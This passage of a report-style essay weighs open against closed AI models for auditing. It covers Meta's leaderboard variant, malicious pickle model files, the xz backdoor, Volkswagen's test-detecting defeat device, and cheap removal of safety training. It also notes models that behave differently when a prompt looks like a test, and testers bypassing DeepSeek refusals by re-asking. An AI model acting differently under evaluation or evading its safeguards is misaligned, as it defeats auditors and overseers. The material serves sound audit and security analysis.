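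Version histories are also unreliable. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), Ajibode and colleagues found 148 ways of naming releases. About 41% of changes to weight files appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. An auditor who tested a model in March may therefore find a different one under the same name in June, with no explanation.

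Hugging Face keeps every earlier version and a hash of each weight file, so an auditor can at least prove that a file changed and go back to the old one. Customers of a closed model cannot do this. Big companies also neglect versioning, whether or not they publish weights. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 developers they studied, two open (DeepSeek and Meta) and four closed, had not disclosed how they number and retire versions.

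Openness contributes to the shortage of model cards because sites that accept uploads from anyone collect students' exercises and abandoned experiments. Companies also abandon experiments but keep them on internal servers, where researchers can't count them. Popular models are a fairer comparison, and most have cards, though the cards often lack detail.

Developers who use open models do not seem especially troubled by poor documentation. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 17% named insufficient documentation or learning resources as a challenge, while 27% named the cost of computing. Auditors probably need documentation more than they do. A developer can try a model to see whether it works, but trying it won't show an auditor which tests its maker ran and didn't report.

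### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that the Maverick model had taken second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta mentioned only in small print that it had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the weights it published.

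LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could read the answers themselves, then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

Meta had also privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). A developer that tests many variants and reports only the best result will get an inflated score even if all the variants are equally good. If each variant's measured rating is off by a random amount, typically about 10 points, the highest of 27 such ratings will be about 20 points too high on average.

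An auditor has to treat the leaderboard model and the downloadable one as separate systems, because findings about one may not hold for the other. The simplest precaution is to include a hash of the weight files in the audit report. Readers can then hash their own copy to check whether the report applies to it.

As the Claude bugs showed, a model can behave differently even when its weights are the same. Companies that host open models also often store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which can change some answers. The audit report therefore needs to state the numerical precision, serving software, system prompt and any filters, as well as the hash of the weights. Someone who uses Llama through a hosting company has no weights file to check, so they are in much the same position as a customer of a closed model.

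Openness helped expose this mismatch because anyone could download the published Maverick, notice that it answered differently from the leaderboard version, and ask for a new test. Outsiders would find such a substitution much harder to prove with a closed model.

### Model files that run code

An auditor who downloads a model also takes a security risk. Developers who use PyTorch have traditionally saved their models in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and an instruction can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can insert a call that installs a program or sends passwords elsewhere. That call runs as soon as somebody loads the file, and the model may then work normally.

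In early 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One of them opened a connection that let a stranger control the victim's machine. By April 2025, another company, Protect AI, had scanned 1.41 million model repositories on the site and flagged unsafe or suspicious code in 51,700 models. That is nearly 4% if each model has its own repository. The number of real attacks is certainly much smaller, because scanners also flag unusual code that does no harm.

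Scanners also miss some attacks. In February 2025, the firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models whose pickle files were deliberately broken. Hugging Face's scanner failed to flag the files as unsafe. Python carries out the instructions in a pickle file in order, so the malicious code ran before Python reached the broken part.

Hugging Face developed a safer file format, safetensors, that avoids this problem. A safetensors file lists the names, sizes and positions of the model's tables of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It has no place for instructions, so a program that reads it correctly has nothing to execute. However, *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle.

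Some models also come with Python code that the user has to run to load them, and this code can be malicious even if the weights are in a safe format. Auditors can protect themselves by reading the code first and working on an isolated, offline computer. No file format protects against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

This risk does come with openness, or at least with downloading, because a closed model's customers never load its file. It threatens the auditor's computer more than the audit's conclusions, and ordinary precautions prevent most of it. An auditor who receives a closed model's file in confidence should take the same precautions, although the sender is easier to identify and sue.

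### How far open models trail

The strongest public models are closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the number of days since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. A closed Claude model had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor had a score of 368 by December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

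A single figure for how far open models lag behind closed ones can mislead, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out in November. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months over the first months of 2026.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on the task. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 led a website-building leaderboard judged by developers who did not know which model they were rating. But it trailed the closed model Claude Fable 5 by 92 points on a test of professional work. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means graders would prefer the closed model's work about 63% of the time. In cybersecurity, open-weight models were six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

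Open models may be further behind closed ones than popular tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and estimated the lag at four to six months when the test questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were private. The difference may be because some open models had trained on the public questions, but outsiders cannot check this without the training data.

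Open models are less capable than the best closed ones because the companies with the strongest models don't publish their weights. This gap limits what anyone can learn about the strongest models by auditing open ones.

If an auditor finds that an open model cannot plan a cyberattack, the model may just lack the skill, in which case the result doesn't show whether a more skilled closed model would refuse. The closed model also has different training data, training methods and filters. Results do not carry over reliably even between open models, as with the lie-detection probes on Gemma and Mistral.

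An open model's success at a task is better evidence of what closed models can do than its failure is. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per attack. Closed models with higher cybersecurity scores can probably do this too. The experiment gives a rough minimum for what closed models could do without safeguards, but no maximum, and it does not show whether their safeguards would stop a customer who asked for such an attack.

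Auditing methods also transfer from open models to closed ones better than findings do. Researchers can develop a probe or search technique on an open model, then ask a company to let them use it on a closed one, though they would have to recheck its accuracy there.

Open models also need audits because so many people use them. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many different models, but it handles only part of the world's AI traffic, and its customers may favor open models more than other developers do. Still, an auditor who finds a fault in one of those eight has found it in a product people depend on, whether or not the finding applies to Claude or ChatGPT.

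## Does public code get better scrutiny than code shown to chosen inspectors?

Publishing a model lets anyone audit it, but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Open AI models are too new to tell how often people audit them. Ordinary software has a longer history, which includes both public code and secret code that companies showed to chosen inspectors.

### The many-eyes claim

The best-known argument for public code is the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," which he made in the 1990s in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. People use a program in different ways and know different tools, so a bug that baffles its author may be obvious to one of a thousand others. Helpers also select themselves, and someone who has taken the trouble to learn how the program works and send in a fix probably has something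 useful to offer. Because helpers can search for bugs independently, adding more of them requires little extra coordination.

Raymond called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Torvalds corrected one detail, saying that the person who finds a bug is often not the one who understands and fixes it. He thought finding it was the bigger challenge.

The argument works best for bugs that annoy users. A security flaw usually annoys nobody, because the program runs normally until an attacker sends it input that no ordinary user would. The argument also assumes that many people are actually looking at the code.

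### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that a large share of websites use to encrypt their connections. One of its features, the heartbeat, lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check whether the stated length was correct. An attacker could send five letters, claim to have sent 60,000, and receive the five letters followed by the next 59,995 characters in the server's memory. Those might include passwords or the secret key that protects the site's traffic.

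The faulty code behind Heartbleed entered OpenSSL on the last day of 2011, and a Google employee found it on March 21, 2014, so anyone could have read it for more than two years. Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* says that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free and none took the time to review the code after its release. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable, as were at least 44 of the top 100 sites.

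At the time, only one person worked on OpenSSL full-time. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) also gives technical reasons for the long delay in finding Heartbleed. Several commercial programs that scan code for this kind of mistake would have missed it because OpenSSL's code was too convoluted for them to analyze. Developers mostly write tests to confirm that correct input gives correct output, and these tests don't catch an attacker's malformed message. Some also measure how much of the code their tests run, but that measurement covers only existing lines, and this fault was a missing check.

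The Finnish company Codenomicon found the bug independently 12 days after Google. Google's team had been reading the source code, while Codenomicon used a fuzzer, a program that feeds software malformed input and checks for odd results. A fuzzer can work without the source code, so Codenomicon might have found the bug in a closed product too.

The fix took only a few lines of code. Within a day of the announcement, all but five of the top 100 sites had installed it. Attacks also began within a day. Durumeric and colleagues checked traffic records from four sites and found no sign of attacks before the announcement. Almost two months later, 3% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable.

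Heartbleed shows that important code can be public for years without anyone reading it carefully. It is weaker evidence that secrecy would have been better, because a closed library with the same mistake and one full-time developer would presumably have had even fewer readers.

### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed was an accident, but in 2024 somebody deliberately hid a backdoor in xz, a set of open-source compression tools included in most versions of Linux. The backdoor could have affected SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

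Developers of a package like xz keep its source code in a public repository, where every change is on record. For each new version, they also publish a release package, a bundle of files that Linux distributions download and compile. Most people assume that the two match. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explained how the attacker used the difference:

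1. The release package contained an extra line of build instructions that was not in the repository.
2. When somebody compiled the package, this line unpacked a script from what looked like a deliberately damaged sample file for testing. That script unpacked a longer one from a second sample.
3. The longer script checked its surroundings. Unless it was on the right kind of Linux machine and part of a build for a major family of distributions, it did nothing. Freund thought this was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.
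4. If the conditions held, the script added hidden code to the finished compression library.
5. On some distributions, the SSH server loads this library indirectly. The hidden code then replaced a function that the server uses to check a visitor's key.

The repository contained most of the attack, but in compressed sample files that people can't read by eye. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), looking at the repository "doesn't reveal anything amiss".

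Freund wasn't reviewing xz, and wrote in his report that he was not a security researcher. He noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using too much processing power, and that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A memory-checking tool also gave strange errors. He traced both problems to xz and published his findings on March 29, 2024, about five weeks after the first bad release. By then, the bad versions had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

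Freund noticed the backdoor through its behaviour, so public code did not help at first, but it helped a great deal afterwards. Freund could trace the delay to the library, compare the package with the repository, and identify the changes and the account that made them. Before Freund sent the report, one other developer had isolated the hidden code and another had written a script to detect it, and the report included both. This fits Torvalds's point about finders and fixers. With a closed product, Freund would have had to report a half-second delay to the supplier and hope for an answer. In this case, the supplier's own account had made the malicious changes, and Freund thought it less likely that someone had broken into the account than that its owner was involved.

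The discovery still involved a lot of luck. The slow step was a search through tables in memory, and a more careful attacker might have made it fast enough to go unnoticed.

### The Huawei centre

The United Kingdom tried selective disclosure with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In November 2010, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury under an agreement between the company and the government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget. Its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014, an oversight board reported on the centre's work every year. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

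According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the inspectors evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies. Some were very basic, such as default passwords. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. Huawei had cut the full copies to six in a later version, which still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

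They also found unsafe code that a hasty reader would have taken for safe. A common way to prevent memory errors is to replace the standard copying function with a safe one, which takes the size of the destination as an extra input and won't copy more than fits. Huawei's code used a function with "SAFE" in its name, but a one-line definition elsewhere made the compiler ignore the size and use the unsafe function. The board wrote that developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

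The inspectors also had to check whether the code they read was the code running in British networks. They could do this by compiling the source code and comparing the result with the program Huawei shipped. The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017.

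Even with the full source code, the centre found it hard to match builds because Huawei did not have reproducible builds, which produce an equivalent program every time. Some of Huawei's compilers could produce different results from the same source code, and its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work. By the end of 2019, the centre had matched eight product builds. It also had to inspect five versions of one 5G base station for four phone companies. The board cautioned that even a perfect match would not show whether the code was good.

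For several years, the board told the government it could give only "limited assurance" about Huawei's equipment. The NCSC demanded repairs and plans. Huawei fixed individual flaws and promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering, but the board saw no credible plan for the money. In 2019, the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and Huawei's patch for them added a command that switched off other protections. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) says Huawei fixed every flaw the centre reported in 2020, but finds no overall improvement in its software quality.

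None of this led to a ban. In January 2020, the government decided that phone companies could keep using Huawei equipment under restrictions, including the centre's continued work. It changed course that July, after new American sanctions cut Huawei off from American chip technology. In October 2022, the government ordered 35 companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) gives the sanctions as the reason, since their effect on Huawei's supply chain meant the NCSC could no longer manage the risk. The NCSC never concluded that the Chinese state had caused the flaws.

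The Huawei centre is probably the closest precedent for the evaluators AI companies have begun to let in. Its staff had time, clearance and specialised tools, and they read code that volunteers would have found very dull. The board published blunt reports without a secret annex, which shows that inspectors can publish their conclusions even when the code is confidential. But the inspectors depended on Huawei to send them the right files, and they could not make it write better software. Nobody else could check Huawei's code for problems they had missed, as later readers of OpenSSL could do for earlier ones.

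### Swiss Post's voting system

Hired experts reviewed Swiss Post's internet voting system before Swiss Post opened the source code to outside researchers in early 2019 as part of a public test. Within weeks, three of those researchers had found a flaw that could have let an insider change votes without detection.

The system encrypts each vote. Before anyone decrypts the votes, several servers shuffle and re-encrypt them in turn, so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. Someone who controls a server could swap votes during this step, so each server has to produce a mathematical proof that it has only reordered them. Anyone with the right software can check the proof.

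The proof relies on commitments. A commitment is like a sealed envelope. It fixes a number without revealing it, and the sender can later open it to show the number but should not be able to change it. Here is a toy version. To commit to the vote 2, a server picks a random number, say 4, and publishes

2⁴ × 8² = 1,024.

To open the commitment, it reveals the 2 and the 4, and anyone can redo the sum. But 8 is 2³, and a server that knows this can cheat. It can claim that the vote was 3 and the random number was 1, because

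2¹ × 8³ = 1,024

as well. Real systems replace 2 and 8 with numbers hundreds of digits long and use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can work out how they are related. Someone who chose the numbers may know the relation anyway, and cryptographers call this knowledge a trapdoor.

Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, showed that the Swiss software left such a trapdoor open to the authority running the shuffle. To demonstrate it, they changed the votes 2, 2, 3 and 7 to 2, 3, 3 and 7 and produced a proof that the official checking software accepted. An outside hacker would have needed an insider's knowledge to do this, but the proofs exist to protect the election from insiders.

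Lewis, Pereira and Teague soon found a second flaw, in the proofs that the system had decrypted votes correctly. Their paper, *How not to prove your election outcome*, explains that the flaw would have let a cheating server turn valid votes into nonsense that nobody would count.

This case favours publication more clearly than the others, because hired reviewers and volunteers examined the same system. The comparison is unfair, though, because the last reviewers get credit for the faults they find, while nobody counts the faults that earlier reviewers removed. Only three people found the flaw, and they happened to know this area of cryptography well. Publication let them volunteer, so Swiss Post did not need to know in advance whom to hire.

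In 2019, researchers who wanted official access to the source code of a Swiss internet voting system had to register and accept limits on when they could publish. Since July 2022, Swiss regulations have required the source code and documentation of such systems to be public. Anyone may study and run the code and publish what they find, and people who report flaws can receive a reward. The federal government also commissions its own expert reviews, so Switzerland now uses both public scrutiny and chosen inspectors.

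Two of the three researchers later helped write one of those reviews, the *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System* (2022) by Haines, Pereira and Teague. It found that the documentation had become much clearer, which "exposed many issues that were already present". Experts can miss faults in public code that is badly explained. Other outsiders also found a problem in the revised system before its planned use in 2022. *A privacy attack on the SwissPost e-voting system*, by Cortier, Debant and Gaudry, showed that dishonest authorities could learn, without detection, how several voters of their choice had voted.

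### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel software was neither public nor open to inspectors. Regulators used black-box tests, running the cars on rollers in a laboratory and measuring their exhaust emissions over a fixed pattern of speeds that was known in advance.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by testing diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides there than in the laboratory. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating. Road tests could show that the cars behaved differently, but not how the software caused the difference.

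Boing Boing's *Dieselgate* (2015) reported that two independent researchers, Daniel Lange and Felix Domke, bought Volkswagen engine computers on eBay and extracted the code. Domke found a routine called the "acoustic function", which compared the car's speed, the time since the engine started and a few other things with the pattern of the official test. If they matched, the car kept its emissions low. Domke confirmed this by driving the test pattern and recording what the engine computer did.

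Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), built a tool to look for defeat devices automatically. They ran it on about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible defeat device in 406 versions spanning eight years. They also found a different device in Fiat Chrysler cars.

An inspector with access to the source code might still have missed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The routine responsible had a harmless name and became active only when a carmaker entered certain settings, according to UC San Diego, where some of the researchers who studied the code worked. Without Volkswagen's settings, an inspector would have seen a feature that might never be switched on. Readers of X's published feed code have the same problem wherever the company replaced a cutoff with 9.99, because they can't see the real value.

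The road tests exposed Volkswagen's cheating because the cars' software could not detect them. An AI auditor who uses the same published questions every year gives a developer a similar chance to build a system that behaves well only when tested. A language model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, even if nobody programmed it to.

### What AI changed in 2026

Many of these faults went unnoticed because careful reading is slow and there were too few readers. AI models have largely removed that shortage. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 newly recorded software vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but that share has barely changed, so defenders face about twice as many exploited flaws as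 the year before.

Owners of closed software also use language models to find flaws in it. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any full year before, and credited language models for the volume. But anyone can use a model to inspect public code, whereas the owner of closed code decides who inspects it and whether to announce the results.

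Fixes have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. Some of the rest may be recent or minor, but a project with one full-time developer, as OpenSSL once was, cannot handle hundreds of reports at once. For many projects, fixing bugs now seems harder than finding them, contrary to what Torvalds thought.

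The delay is more dangerous for public code because when an open-source project publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was. This is how GLM-5.3 could build its Firefox attacks.

Another approach is to prove that a whole class of bug is absent. A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument about a program, precise enough for a computer to verify every step. These proofs used to take people years to write, and the one for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. For one library, the proof shows that test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size.

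Heartbleed was a memory error, so a proof that OpenSSL never reads past the end of a message would have ruled it out. A user can check such a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, whether a person or an AI. But a proof covers only the property and the code that someone chose to verify. The xz attacker added hidden code during compilation, so a proof about the repository's source code would have remained true while the compiled library contained a backdoor.

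### How far this carries over to AI models

Much of an AI system is ordinary software. The serving code, filters, training scripts and drivers can lack a check, as OpenSSL did, or contain a routine like Volkswagen's, and people can find such problems by reading the code or using proofs. The compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025 was a problem of this kind.

Nobody can read a model's weights as instructions, the way they can read source code. The xz attacker put the payload in compressed sample files because reviewers skip files they can't read, and a model's weights are one enormous file of this sort. Publishing the weights lets people run and test the model, but it doesn't make them readers in Raymond's sense. The hidden-behaviour experiments showed that even good tools miss a lot.

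Raymond's point about the variety of users holds up better than the point about many people reading the code. Millions of people with different languages, jobs and habits will try things that no test team thought of, and some will notice when an answer looks wrong, as Freund noticed a slow login. Customers of a closed model can do this too, but open weights make it easier to follow up, because users can reproduce the strange behaviour on an unchanged copy and pass the case to someone with better tools.

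Matching the inspected file to the deployed one is easier for weights than it was for Huawei's products, because weights aren't compiled between inspection and deployment. Comparing the two files' hashes is enough, provided the inspector knows which file the server has loaded. Tracing a model back to its training data and code is harder than anything HCSEC attempted, because a second training run would produce different weights, as with Apertus.

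Repair carries over least well from conventional software to AI models. The OpenSSL developers added a few lines of code, and anyone could see that those lines closed the hole. A model has no equivalent line to correct, so its developer can only retrain it or put a filter in front of it, then test again to see whether the fault has gone and whether a new one has appeared. The fix may disable something else, as happened with Huawei's patch for its broadband equipment.

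## What stands in the way of opening every layer?

The Olmo and Apertus teams published almost everything they made themselves. Most developers publish far less, for reasons that range from avoiding serious dangers to saving themselves trouble. Some of these reasons still apply when the only reader is an auditor who has promised to keep the material secret, but most do not.

### Copying by rivals

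A competitor with a closed model's weights could sell the same service for little more than the cost of running the chips. It could also use the training code to learn the developer's methods and build its own next model sooner. Cen and Alur list trade secret protection among the main interests that limit what auditors can see.

Rivals have tried hard to copy models whose weights they cannot get, using distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, a joint advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused these and three other Chinese companies of the same practice. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi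 K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5.

Although rivals copied the models despite the secrecy, a company that keeps its weights can still limit further copying, which is impossible once the weights are on a rival's computers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent.

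Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold material from auditors than from competitors. A company can show an auditor its training code under a confidentiality agreement, and the main remaining risk is a leak. Much of what auditors want, such as failed safety tests or a record of which version ran on which day, has little value to competitors. A company that calls these trade secrets is probably protecting its reputation.

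Defences against copying can also hinder audits. The agencies advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. An auditor who opens an account and sends thousands of systematic questions looks much like a copier, and could not tell whether the answers had been altered. The auditor could avoid this by registering with the company first, but the company could then detect the test, as the software in Volkswagen's cars did.

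Companies have also started to hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents protecting the exact reasoning as a matter of cyber safety. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that attempts to extract this text in OpenAI's tests succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Smaller models trained on the exact reasoning did better at coding and security work than those trained on summaries. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an autonomous system is going wrong. An auditor with a customer's access also loses this way of noticing problems, but OpenAI could show the reasoning to auditors without showing it to everyone.

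### Misuse that nobody can undo

In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, so the company went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could stop offering it but could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

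Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one group that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. Casper and colleagues write that people have tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

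Some models have few safeguards to remove. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that testers got past this by asking again. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed an attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would be a harder target.

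Moonshot responded by removing cyberattack material from its next model's training data and from the tasks used in later training, while keeping general coding. It published that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model gets up to three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel into a working attack. A version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5% of the test tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

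The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. This is probably because finding a bug to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it, and Moonshot wanted the model to stay good at finding bugs to fix.

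Moonshot's defence is that it does not want open weights to push the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is behind the best closed models. By its count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7% on the same test, so withholding K3.1 Pro would have denied attackers little. The comparison with closed models is less convincing, because their makers can watch for misuse and ban users, so an attacker can't use them as freely. A rule of staying behind the best closed models also permits more dangerous releases every time those models improve. Moonshot also argues, in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), that open weights help defenders check old software that nobody else looks at.

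Defenders of open weights point out that closed models share part of the weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed safeguards from the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold. But OpenAI could inspect the training examples or withdraw the service. A US government report concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended watching for growing capabilities, which have grown a great deal since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the more durable point that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though it identifies the few who are highly motivated as a concern.

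Filtering hazardous text out of training data seems to work better for biology than for hacking. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested models trained without text about biological hazards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material through fine-tuning as safeguards added after training did. The filter used less than 1% of the training compute but discarded many harmless documents. Another team's filter did not work on gpt-oss. Users may also be able to supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. Encrypted weights that run only with the developer's authorisation might help, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier-scale model.

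Filtering leaves a gap in an otherwise open release. The developer can publish the documents it kept, but the ones it removed, collected in one place, would help someone plan an attack. An auditor needs to see both sets to check the filter.

The case against publishing the weights is strong for a model that can find and exploit flaws on its own, but it doesn't apply to letting an auditor examine the weights on the developer's own machines. The case against publishing the other layers is much weaker, although publishing a filter or a ranking system can help people evade it.

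### Other people's words and records

Copyright and privacy both limit what a developer can publish, but they deserve different amounts of sympathy.

Some developers may lawfully train on texts that they may not republish. Others had no right to their copies, and openness puts them at legal risk. Meta's February 2023 paper on the first Llama model listed its training sources, including a collection of pirated books called Books3. Authors who sued Meta that July used the list against it. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company that has watched these cases has a good reason to say as little as possible about its data, but that reason shouldn't satisfy the public, because unlawful copying is one of the things an auditor might look for.

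Publishing personal data is itself harmful. A phone number may go unnoticed on an old web page until a developer collects it in a searchable dataset, and deleting it from the dataset later does not delete other people's copies. Publishing only the model's weights can also expose such details. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers got the language model GPT-2 to repeat real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training text.

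A developer can still publish a list of sources, as the Apertus team does, so that website owners can check whether their sites are on it. It can also let auditors inspect the data privately, as IBM does. But private inspection still has legal limits. Cen and Alur note that even European regulators may handle personal data only as far as is necessary and proportionate. An auditor may therefore get a sample, or the right to run searches, instead of a full copy. The law forbids even looking at some material, such as the abuse images linked from LAION-5B.

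### Parts that belong to someone else

An AI developer can't publish what it doesn't own. It may have paid to train on a newspaper's archive under a contract that forbids sharing the articles. Its model also almost certainly depends on code owned by a chip maker.

Nvidia's software is part open and part proprietary. The kernel modules, which connect the processor to the Linux operating system, have been open source since 2022. Nvidia publishes their code with every driver release, under the MIT and GPLv2 licences. Older processors can use either these modules or a proprietary version, but Blackwell and later processors, including the B300s that trained Olmicro, work only with the open modules.

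The layer above is closed. It includes the driver part of CUDA, the software through which programs send calculations to the processor. When Nvidia opened the kernel modules, it said that CUDA and the other user-mode drivers would stay closed source, and that the open modules would use the same firmware as before. In *Open Source?*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, cypherpunks2 (2025) complains that Nvidia has moved much of the low-level control of the chip into this firmware, which it ships only in compiled form. Nvidia has published the source code of some higher-level libraries, such as NCCL, which moves data between processors, but not that of cuBLAS, which does much of the matrix arithmetic.

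An auditor can therefore read the code Linux uses to communicate with the processor, but not most of the code that determines how the processor performs the model's calculations. The open part also can't run usefully on its own, because all of the driver's components must come from the same release.

Most audits can manage without this code. The auditor can run the same weights on chips from two makers and compare the answers. A large difference would suggest a fault like the compiler bug that affected Claude, though small differences in rounding are normal. The comparison would not expose a hidden way into the machine. Finding that would require the chip maker's cooperation, since an AI company that has never received the source code can't show it to anyone, even in confidence. Huawei let British inspectors read its code, but it stood to lose a national market if it refused.

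### The cost of a release

Storing checkpoints costs far less than training a model. Keeping a hundred complete checkpoints of the 70B Apertus model, at 1.2 terabytes each, would cost about $29,000 a year at an assumed $20 per terabyte a month. Training the original version cost roughly $22 million at commercial prices.

People's time costs more. Lawyers have to check thousands of data sources, and engineers have to remove passwords from the code, separate it from private systems and explain it to outsiders. The Apertus team lost track of some of its own files during training, and a company that had never planned to publish would presumably have worse records. The work also has to continue. Nobel and colleagues point out that anyone who has adapted an open-weight model must redo the changes whenever the developer releases a new one, which is a heavy burden for small teams.

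Expense is a weak excuse for rich companies. Nvidia publishes its kernel code with each release, and X made a large code release after missing its own four-week schedule. Small developers have a stronger case, but a confidential audit would spare them some of the expense, because an auditor can work with untidy files and ask the engineers to explain them.

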